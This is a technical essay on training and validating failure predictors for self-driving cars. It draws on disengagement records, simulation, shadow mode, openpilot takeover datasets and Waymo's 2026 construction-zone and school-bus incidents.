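BMW's trajectory network was trained on one planner's planned paths. If a new planner produced more sharply curved paths in normal driving, the network might well raise frequent false alarms. But if an update fixed the erratic plans in a particular kind of scene, the network could stop warning there without retraining.

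BMW's network for predicting failures from the car's motion associated slow driving with failure. An update that makes the car slow down near roadworks might therefore raise the predicted failure probability there, even though the car is driving more carefully.

Moving to a new city changes both the scenes a car encounters and the mistakes it makes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of failures by Waymo's cars in 2026 that would both count as "entered a freeway construction zone". In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between the cones that closed off a lane. A predictor that had learned to recognise the ramp signs might not have recognised the cones.

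New hardware has similar effects. Mounting a camera higher or fitting a wider lens shifts everything in the picture, and BMW's image network relied on differences between successive pictures. A better sensor may also remove the failures caused by poor visibility. Moving the software to a heavier vehicle changes the normal range of braking and steering.

### The same records can repair the car

Developers often use disengagement records to repair the driving system. In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used them to retrain the planner of autonomous buses on fixed routes. Failures on such routes tend to cluster at a few difficult places, such as left turns across traffic, so one good repair can invalidate a large share of a bus operator's records.

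Their planner had already learned from about a million samples of human driving. The buses logged a disengagement whenever 30 frames of autonomous driving were followed by 20 frames of manual driving. The researchers replayed all the logged cases in simulation and kept the 756 in which the planner consistently failed. They then trained it further:

1. They made safe variants of each case by slightly changing the bus's position, direction or speed, or by removing road users who had no influence on it.
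2. They made unsafe variants, for example by putting a slow vehicle in front of the bus or pushing the bus towards a collision.
3. They trained the planner to imitate the human's correction in the original cases and safe variants, while an additional term kept it from changing too much.
4. They used a contrastive loss to make the planner's internal representation of each case resemble the safe variant more than the unsafe one.

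If s₊ is the similarity between the original and the safe variant, s₋ the similarity between the original and the unsafe one, and τ a setting that controls how strongly differences count, the contrastive loss is

loss = −ln[ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ)) ]

Suppose τ is 0.5 and s₊ is 0.8. If the unsafe variant is almost as similar, with s₋ at 0.6, the loss is 0.51. If training lowers s₋ to −0.2, the loss falls to 0.13.

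Yang and colleagues tested the planners in simulation on more than 2,500 past disengagements. Higher is better in every column.

| Planner | Overall | Collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 44.56 | 94.61 | 42.87 | 41.08 | 61.28 |
| Retrained directly on the records | 51.53 | 94.49 | 60.04 | 44.50 | 60.88 |
| Retrained with safe variants added | 51.23 | 94.05 | 60.72 | 37.74 | 61.00 |
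| DTCCL | 69.66 | 96.48 | 85.67 | 75.42 | 58.70 |

DTCCL's overall score is 56% higher than the original planner's and 35% higher than direct retraining's. The paper reports a gain of 48.6%, which matches neither figure. The abstract gives this as the gain over direct retraining, while the results section gives it as the gain over the original planner. Adding safe variants alone didn't help, so the improvement seems to come from the unsafe variants and the contrastive loss.

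The gain is large, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often the buses disengaged on the road afterwards, or whether the test included the 756 training cases. If it did, those cases could make up as much as 30% of the test.

A developer who wants both to fix a fault and to train a predictor should usually fix the fault first, because the fix protects people without anyone having to react to a warning. The predictor can then learn from the failures that remain. The developer could find these by replaying the old records with the new planner and removing the ones it now handles.

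This works only if the developer holds some records out of the repair. Suppose a planner is retrained on 800 of 1,000 records. In simulation, it then passes 720 of those 800 but only 100 of the 200 held out. The held-out records show that the planner still fails in about half of such scenes. Replaying all 1,000 together would give a failure rate of only 18%, which would make the problem look mostly solved.

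DTCCL's replay, like DRARL's filter, can discard real failures along with unnecessary takeovers, so the discarded cases might still be useful to a predictor.

### A better car produces fewer new records

Each repair also reduces the number of new records. Suppose a fleet drives the same distance every three months and records 600 disengagements with version 1. Every three months, a new version fixes half of the remaining failures and adds no new ones.

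| Version | New records | All records so far | Records of failures that still occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 300 | 900 | 600 |
| 3 | 150 | 1,050 | 450 |
| 4 | 75 | 1,125 | 300 |
| 5 | about 38 | about 1,163 | about 188 |

The total stays below 1,200 records, less than half of what BMW collected, no matter how long the fleet keeps driving. The useful part of that total starts to shrink with version 3. To keep collecting 600 new records per version, the developer would have to double the distance driven each time.

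The new records are also needed to check whether the predictor still works. With the 75 records from version 4, a measured catch rate of 80% would be uncertain by about 9 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 57%, as in the earlier example, but a drop of five points could easily go unnoticed.

A predictor in use can also distort the new records. If a safety driver takes over because of a false alarm, the recording looks like a correctly predicted failure, and retraining on it reinforces the mistake. The developer can avoid this by hiding the predictor's warnings from the safety driver during test drives and comparing them with the takeovers later.

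### What a replay can bring up to date

If a company has saved the raw sensor data, it can run old drives through new software without putting a car on the road. This can update only some of the predictor's inputs.

| Input or label | Can new software recompute it? |
| --- | --- |
| Camera images | Not necessary while the camera stays the same |
| Detected objects and the detector's confidence | Yes |
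| Planned path at a single moment | Yes, from the car's recorded position and speed |
| A series of planned paths | Only while the new software would have driven almost the same way |
| Speed, steering and acceleration | No |
| The disengagement | No, though a simulation can estimate whether the car would have failed |

The recorded car follows the old software's decisions throughout. Suppose it was travelling at a steady 50 km/h and the new software would have braked gently, at 1 metre per second squared. After t seconds, the distance between the recorded car and the one the new software would have driven is

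distance = ½ × 1 × t²

That is half a metre after one second, 4.5 metres after three and 24.5 metres after seven. By then the recorded images show the junction from a place the new car would not yet have reached, and the new planner responds to a situation it would have avoided. If the developer accepts an error of one metre, the log is usable for only 1.4 seconds, less than half of one BMW sample.

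Old logs are most useful for scenes where the new software would drive much as the old software did. The car is also more likely to fail in the same way in those scenes, so the old label is more likely to still be correct. If an update changes the car's behavior early in a scene, the inputs recorded after that point and the label may no longer be correct.

Replay also affects what a company should store. Keeping only the car's motion and planned paths is cheap, but new software can't recompute either without the sensor data. A company that deletes its video may be left with thousands of plans from a planner it no longer uses. Saving more than ten seconds also helps, because driving software tracks objects over time and needs some earlier data before its output settles.

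### When nobody is behind the wheel

Manual disengagements end when the safety driver leaves the car. In the year to November 2025, driverless cars covered 4.192 million of the more than 9 million test miles in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That is nearly half, up from 12% a year earlier. A driverless car can still make the mistakes that a safety driver would have stopped, but there is no takeover to record, so the developer has to look for other signs.

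Requests for remote assistance resemble automatic disengagements, because the software makes them when it detects a problem. Under California's rules, a remote assistant advises the car or gives it a new goal but doesn't drive it. These requests can give a predictor many examples of situations the software finds difficult, but they can miss problems the software doesn't detect, such as a construction zone it fails to recognise.

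The assistant's answer can also be wrong. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin in January 2026, after Waymo's school-bus fix. The car stopped and prompted an assistant in Michigan to say whether a school bus with active signals was present. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A developer who used that answer as a label would have recorded the failure as a success.

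The number of requests also depends on company policy. Waymo told NHTSA that its fix for freeway construction zones included more remote assistance for cars that enter one. More requests after such a change wouldn't necessarily mean the cars were driving worse.

Stops are easier to detect. California now requires companies to report an "immobilization" when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. But a stop may be the safest response to a problem, or it may have nothing to do with the car's driving, as when activists stopped robotaxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

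Many stops can also have one cause. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. A predictor trained on these stops would mostly learn to recognise traffic lights without power. The cars eventually completed their trips, according to the California State Assembly, so many of these stops might not count as immobilizations under the new definition.

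Companies can also search their logs for hard braking, although California requires hard-braking reports only for vehicles with a testing permit. Hard braking may show that a car detected a hazard late, but searching for it would miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus at a steady speed.

Incident reports come from people who saw something go wrong, so they can include failures the software did not detect, but they are incomplete. Waymo linked 12 citations to its school-bus fault, while Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The first known case led to no citation. The fault would not have appeared in crash reports, because it caused no collisions.

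Once a company knows about a failure, it can write a rule to find more examples, such as every drive in which the car passed a school bus's extended stop arm. The rule can produce many labels quickly, but it finds only that type of failure, which someone has to discover first.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's construction-zone incidents show how failures are discovered in a driverless service. One car entered a closed zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more such events occurred on April 19. On May 18, seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

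Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and resumed freeway service on June 25.

On November 5, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the California DMV banned Waymo from freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem, the agency confirmed in a statement to CBS News.

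The November failures don't prove that the spring records were still valid, because the software had changed and the DMV's statement describes where the cars went, not what caused the mistake. The records might have helped a predictor recognise closed lanes, or taught it signs of a fault that no longer existed. The published accounts don't show that a predictor would have predicted any of these failures.

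The 16 construction-zone events described here also include very few independent cases, because they happened on only four days and several cars probably encountered the same signs or cones.

California's ban applies only to operating or testing driverless vehicles. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market but continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over before a closed lane, Waymo again gets a disengagement record, now from its current software.

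## Can a developer manage with fewer disengagements of its own?

A developer can do much of a predictor's training without its own disengagements, but it needs some to test whether the predictor works. Other training examples can come from recordings of human driving, from simulation or from other people's cars. These sources are all cheaper than waiting for a test car to fail, but none provides quite the same information as a disengagement.

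| Source | What it supplies | Main cost | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human driving, compared with the software's choices | Many labels for the developer's own software | Recordings the software hasn't trained on | The consequences of the software's mistakes |
| Simulated failures | Failures of the current planner, on demand | A simulator and computing time | Most perception failures and realistic reactions by others |
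| Public takeover recordings | Thousands of real takeovers | Permission and adaptation | The developer's own software, sensors and safety drivers |

### Labels from human driving

In 2018, Hecker and colleagues trained a failure predictor without using any takeovers. A human drove the car throughout, and the researchers compared the human's driving with what a driving model would have done. They had about 150,000 short sequences from Swiss roads, which they divided into three equal parts:

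1. They trained a driving model on the first part. It received four camera frames and the car's recent speed and steering, and predicted the current speed and steering-wheel angle.
2. They ran this model on the second part, labelled the moments when its predictions were far from the human's driving, and trained the failure predictor on those labels.
3. They tested both models on the third part.

The researchers kept the first two parts of the recordings separate because a driving model makes unusually few mistakes on its training data. This meant they could train the driving model on only a third of the recordings.

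If A and S are the human's steering angle and speed, and A′ and S′ are the model's predictions, the model fails at that moment when

|A − A′| ≥ angle limit, or |S − S′| ≥ speed limit

A scene counts as hazardous if the model fails at any point in the next two seconds. For example, if the limits are 10 degrees for steering and 5 km/h for speed, a steering difference of 8 degrees is acceptable, but predicting 46 km/h when the human is driving at 40 is a failure.

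Hecker and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a human took over in the scenes the predictor rated most hazardous. For comparison, they handed over the same amount of driving at regular intervals. With the loosest limits and 25% human driving, they report a safety gain of 153.7% over regular handovers.

They don't define this gain. It can't be the increase in the number of failures avoided, because their figure for 40% human driving would then mean avoiding 180% of all failures. The most likely meaning is that regular handovers leave about 2.5 times as many failures as the predictor does. On that reading, these are the shares of failures that remain:

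| Driving done by the human | Regular handovers | Limits of 5° and 2 km/h | Limits of 7° and 3 km/h | Limits of 10° and 5 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 63% | 46% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 44% | 28% | 13% |

The predictor also outperformed uncertainty estimates from Monte Carlo dropout, and Kuhn's predictors later outperformed a deep ensemble. It worked best with loose limits on differences in speed and steering, probably because small differences are mostly random variation in how people drive.

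The labels have other weaknesses. The driving model failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no information about which way the car was going to turn. It also received the human's speed and steering from the previous second, so it could do well most of the time by repeating them. A large error may therefore mean only that the human had just braked or started to turn. The test also treats the human's driving as correct by definition, so it can't show whether a handover would have made anyone safer.

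### Running the software without letting it drive

Shadow mode applies the same comparison to the software a developer wants to test. The software runs in a car that a human or another system is driving. It receives live sensor data and plans a path, but its commands never reach the steering or the brakes. If its plan differs too much from what the car does, the car saves the recording. A planner that knows the route won't produce false labels at every junction as Hecker's model did.

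*An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to propose this way of selecting data from customers' cars. It also describes an offline version, in which developers run the software on recordings and look for anomalies at set checkpoints.

One example comes from users of openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software made by comma.ai. It runs on a device mounted behind the windscreen, and it can steer within the lane and keep a distance from the car ahead. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of recordings from these devices. In 63% of the clips, the car's factory assistance was active and openpilot ran without controlling the car. These clips still include the acceleration and curve that openpilot's model would have applied. The researchers used them to study takeovers, but someone else could use them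 to look for moments when the model's output differed from what the car did.

Disagreement labels could be very cheap. Suppose a human drives for 200 hours and the software compares its plan with the human's driving four times a second, or 2.88 million times. If 0.5% of the comparisons exceed the limit and each disagreement lasts three seconds, there are 1,200 disagreements. Suppose reviewers spend five minutes on each and judge 300 to be software mistakes. At the low prices used earlier, the driving costs $11,000 and the review $3,000, or about $47 per mistake, compared with at least $1,420 per disengagement at Nuro's 2025 rate.

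The recorded driving may be free. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a public collection of 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Sensor data is available for only 128 of them, because the full set takes up more than 200 terabytes. The collection also has no driving at night or in heavy rain, so a developer would have to find labels for those conditions elsewhere.

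The labels are also easy to renew. After an update, the developer can run the new software on the same human driving to get new labels, whereas a disengagement is tied to the version that was driving.

However, the software's decisions aren't carried out in shadow mode, so their results can't be observed. If the software would follow other cars too closely, the human driver still keeps a longer distance, and the software is never tested behind a braking lorry with too little room to stop. The comparison may show that it would have sped up, but not that it would have crashed. Disagreements also include harmless differences in style, such as whether to overtake, so the 1,200 cases in the example need reviewing.

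### Failures made in simulation

In simulation, the software does have to live with its decisions. *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024) describes how to produce failures from recorded drives:

1. Cut each recording into short, overlapping scenarios of equal length.
2. Let the planner drive the simulated car, while the other road users follow their recorded paths.
3. Stop when the car reaches its goal or fails.
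4. If the planner has failed by choosing an invalid path, save everything it encountered in that scenario.

The scenarios are short so that the simulated car can't drift far from the recorded one. The paper uses the saved failures to improve the planner, but a developer could also train a failure predictor on them. The planned paths would be the natural input, since this kind of replay doesn't produce new camera images. In Kuhn's test with real disengagements, a predictor given only planned paths reached an AUC of 0.872.

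Overlapping scenarios make the number of failures look larger than it is. Cutting 100 hours of recordings into 15-second scenarios that start five seconds apart gives 72,000 scenarios. A planner that fails in 1% of them produces 720 failures, but each moment appears in three scenarios, so the failures may come from only about 240 separate situations.

If the failures are simulated, the success examples should come from the same simulator. With successes from real driving, the predictor could score almost perfectly by distinguishing simulated data from real data, for instance by unnaturally smooth movements, and would then be useless on the road.

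It is an open question how much accuracy a predictor trained on simulated failures loses in real traffic. Neither Stocco and Calzana nor Grewal and colleagues measured this loss in their simulated-car studies, since they didn't train on failures or test on real roads. A developer can measure it by testing its predictor on both simulated failures and real disengagements. If the AUC were 0.88 in simulation and 0.70 on the road, the developer would know not to rely on the simulated score. Even a modest number of real disengagements would be enough to detect a gap that large.

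### Takeovers by openpilot users

Two public data sets, ADAS-TO and BATON, come mainly from openpilot devices. ADAS-TO has grown since its first release in March 2026, and the table gives the size that Wang and Zhou report for November. The BATON figures cover the fixed part that Wang and colleagues use to compare predictors, while the full collection has 204.9 hours.

| | ADAS-TO | BATON |
| --- | --- | --- |
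| Takeovers | 16,446 | 1,793 |
| Drivers | 364 | 150 |
| Recordings | 20-second clips | 162.1 hours of driving |
| Cameras | Road | Road and cabin |
| Other data | Speed, steering, pedals, radar, assistance status | The same, plus type of road and driver attention |
| Source | Researchers' own drives, volunteers and an earlier public data set | Researchers' own drives and volunteers |
| Access | On request | Processed data open to all, most raw video only after screening |

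Many BATON contributors had already posted their drives online, but the researchers still asked each of them directly for permission to use the recordings in research. They also removed the GPS coordinates and blurred passengers' faces. Contributors can withdraw their recordings at any time, so a developer who uses the data needs to track which drives went into which model.

BATON's licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, rules out commercial use. A university group can train on the data under this licence, but a company building a product would need separate permission.

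Both collections also get much of their data from a few drivers. Ten drivers supplied 40% of the clips in the first release of ADAS-TO, and five supplied 31% of BATON's hours. A predictor trained on either may partly learn those drivers' habits and the roads they use most.

In the first release of ADAS-TO, only 285 of 15,659 clips (1.8%) met the researchers' test for a critical case. In those clips, the car was either less than three seconds from a collision at its current closing speed or less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

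The researchers used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to look for early signs of danger in these 285 clips. In 59.3% of them, it found useful signs, such as brake lights or a red traffic light, at least three seconds before the takeover. But the researchers already knew these clips were critical, and they don't report how often the model finds such signs in uneventful driving, where brake lights and red lights are common too.

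### Why an owner's takeover differs from a safety driver's

A robotaxi under test is supposed to complete the whole trip, so a takeover usually means something went wrong or looked as if it might. Most takeovers by owners are just for turns, lane changes or stops, and nobody has told them when to intervene.

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* discusses an earlier study of eight Cadillac drivers and eight Tesla drivers, which sorted 739 takeovers into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive. A safety driver, by contrast, has little reason to take over just to go faster.

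In ADAS-TO, Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to separate takeovers that drivers had planned from those forced by a risk or a system limit. They used simple rules, such as whether the driver signalled and then turned. Four experts checked 500 clips and agreed with the rules on 84% of them. Of the clips that the rules labelled as forced, 77% were actually forced. A developer who trained on these clips would therefore have almost a quarter of its failure labels wrong.

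Owners can also use steering assistance and speed control separately. In BATON's unfiltered records, both switched off together in only 244 of 2,224 takeovers. In the rest, only one was still on when the driver took back full control. The best detector recognised 79% of takeovers from steering assistance alone but only 30% of those in which both switched off together. The second kind is closer to a robotaxi disengagement, so the overall score overstates how well the detector would work for a robotaxi developer.

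The sensors also differ. Each clip in the two collections shows a single front view of the road, while a robotaxi may have many cameras and lidar. A predictor trained on openpilot video would at least have to learn the new camera positions before it could use the robotaxi's images.

### Does a predictor work on someone else's car?

BATON provides some evidence on how well a model works with new drivers and cars. Wang and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict takeovers within the next three seconds. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores about 0.12 on this measure in the test with new drivers.

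| What was new in the test | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Later drives by the same drivers | 0.532 |
| Drivers | 0.479 |
| Car models | 0.443 |

The scores fall only moderately, but the differences are approximate because each row uses different test drives. The steering software was also largely the same in training and testing, even though the car models were new. In 96% of BATON's transitions between manual and assisted driving, openpilot steered and the factory system controlled the speed.

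With new drivers, the models were also mostly recognising that the driver was already braking or steering. Without any sign of the driver's intervention, the score for new drivers fell to 0.056, compared with 0.035 for guessing. At one false alarm an hour, the best models found 28% of takeovers with the driver's inputs and at most 2% without them.

Wang and Zhou's study of cars approaching a vehicle ahead gives a somewhat better result. Their model uses the size of the gap, how fast it is closing, and how far that speed exceeds what a typical human driver would allow. It estimates whether the assistance will disengage in the next quarter of a second, and it reached an AUC of 0.765 on drivers who weren't in the training data. They did not give the model the driver's inputs, but the driver could already have started to brake. The model learned from just 308 disengagements across many makes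 of car.

This suggests that simple physical signs of danger carry over between cars and that a model can learn them from a few hundred examples. But a quarter of a second is far too short for a warning, and a robotaxi can fail in many ways that don't involve the vehicle ahead.

### Getting more from few records

Developers usually use pretrained networks to make up for a shortage of data. Kuhn used one for his images, but we can't tell from his accuracy how many fewer disengagements he needed as a result. BATON allows a direct comparison because Wang and colleagues tested the decision-tree model with and without features from V-JEPA 2, a large network already trained on general video.

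| Task | Without video features | With video features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting when the driver will switch assistance on | 0.236 | 0.335 |
| Detecting a takeover | 0.479 | 0.460 |
| Predicting a takeover before the driver acts | 0.056 | 0.049 |

The video features greatly improved predictions of when drivers would switch the assistance on, but slightly lowered the scores for takeovers. Adding the driver's posture from the cabin camera raised the takeover-detection score to 0.514. Posture might help less in a test car, because a safety driver is supposed to be ready at all times.

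General vision-language models can make predictions without any takeover records. Wang and colleagues gave twelve of them three frames from each camera and, in some tests, a written summary of the car's speed, steering and pedals. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.202 for takeover detection, which is better than guessing but well below the trained models. The test had only 36 takeover samples, and newer models may do better.

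Another approach is to train a predictor on many people's cars, then adjust it with a few records from the developer's own cars. Openpilot does something like the first step. Its driving model, which comma.ai trains on users' recordings, estimates the probability of its own disengagement. On five BATON test drives with 30 takeovers, this estimate scored 0.293, against 0.122 for guessing and 0.771 for the decision-tree model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the decision-tree model could use the driver's pedal and steering inputs. Still, the result gives a developer little reason to expect that a predictor trained on a large fleet will work well without adjustment.

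To measure how much pooled training reduces the number of its own disengagements it needs, the developer could fine-tune the pretrained model on 25, 50 and 100 of them and train another model from scratch on the same numbers. If the pretrained model scored as well with 50 disengagements as the other did with 100, pooled training would have halved the number needed.

Choosing what to record can save storage and review time. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* lists several recording triggers besides disagreement, including unusual speed or turning and models that flag anything unlike normal driving. These triggers help a developer find interesting moments in thousands of hours of driving, but they don't make the car fail more often. The developer also needs to keep some randomly chosen driving to count false alarms.

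### A small developer with 100 disengagements

Suppose a company has recorded 100 disengagements in 200 hours of automated driving in one city, and also has 200 hours of human driving. It can run its own planner on the recordings.

A developer can train a path-based predictor on disagreements and simulated failures. With the invented figures above, it would have 300 reviewed disagreements from its human driving and, if the planner also fails in 1% of simulated scenarios, 480 simulated failures. It should keep its 100 disengagements out of training and use them to test the predictor.

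The developer can also train a very simple classifier on the disengagements themselves. Kuhn's classifier with two inputs, the curvature and length of the planned path, reached an AUC of 0.719, and a model with so few inputs doesn't need thousands of examples. The developer can divide the city into five areas, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this for each area. Every disengagement is then tested once, on a model trained without data from the same junction.

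An image network like Kuhn's is a poor choice at this stage. Kuhn's was trained on about 2,000 disengagements, and one trained on 80 would probably memorise the scenes.

The company needs only to set a threshold for some methods, such as an ensemble's spread, the object detector's confidence and scores learned only from successful driving. It can choose the threshold on 100 hours of automated driving and count false alarms in the other 100. If there are four or fewer, it can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below one per ten hours, as long as conditions stay the same.

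The company can then compare all the candidate predictors on the 100 disengagements. With 1,000 success samples from separate stretches of driving, a measured AUC of 0.80 would be uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The company could distinguish a predictor that scores 0.80 from one that scores 0.65, but couldn't reliably choose between 0.80 and 0.82. If the scores are close, it should choose the simplest method, which will also be the easiest to update.

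The catch rate at the chosen threshold matters more than the AUC. If the predictor catches only 30 of the 100 disengagements at a threshold that keeps false alarms below one per ten hours, its true catch rate is probably between 21% and 39%. It might still help engineers find difficult scenes in recordings, but a driver couldn't rely on it for warnings.

The company can't yet validate the predictor for another city, for snow or for any rare type of failure. It also can't show that the predictor will still work after a major update, because a release that fixed half the faults would leave only about 50 relevant disengagements for the next test. Even if the predictor caught all 100 current disengagements, it could be missing as many as 3% of similar failures.
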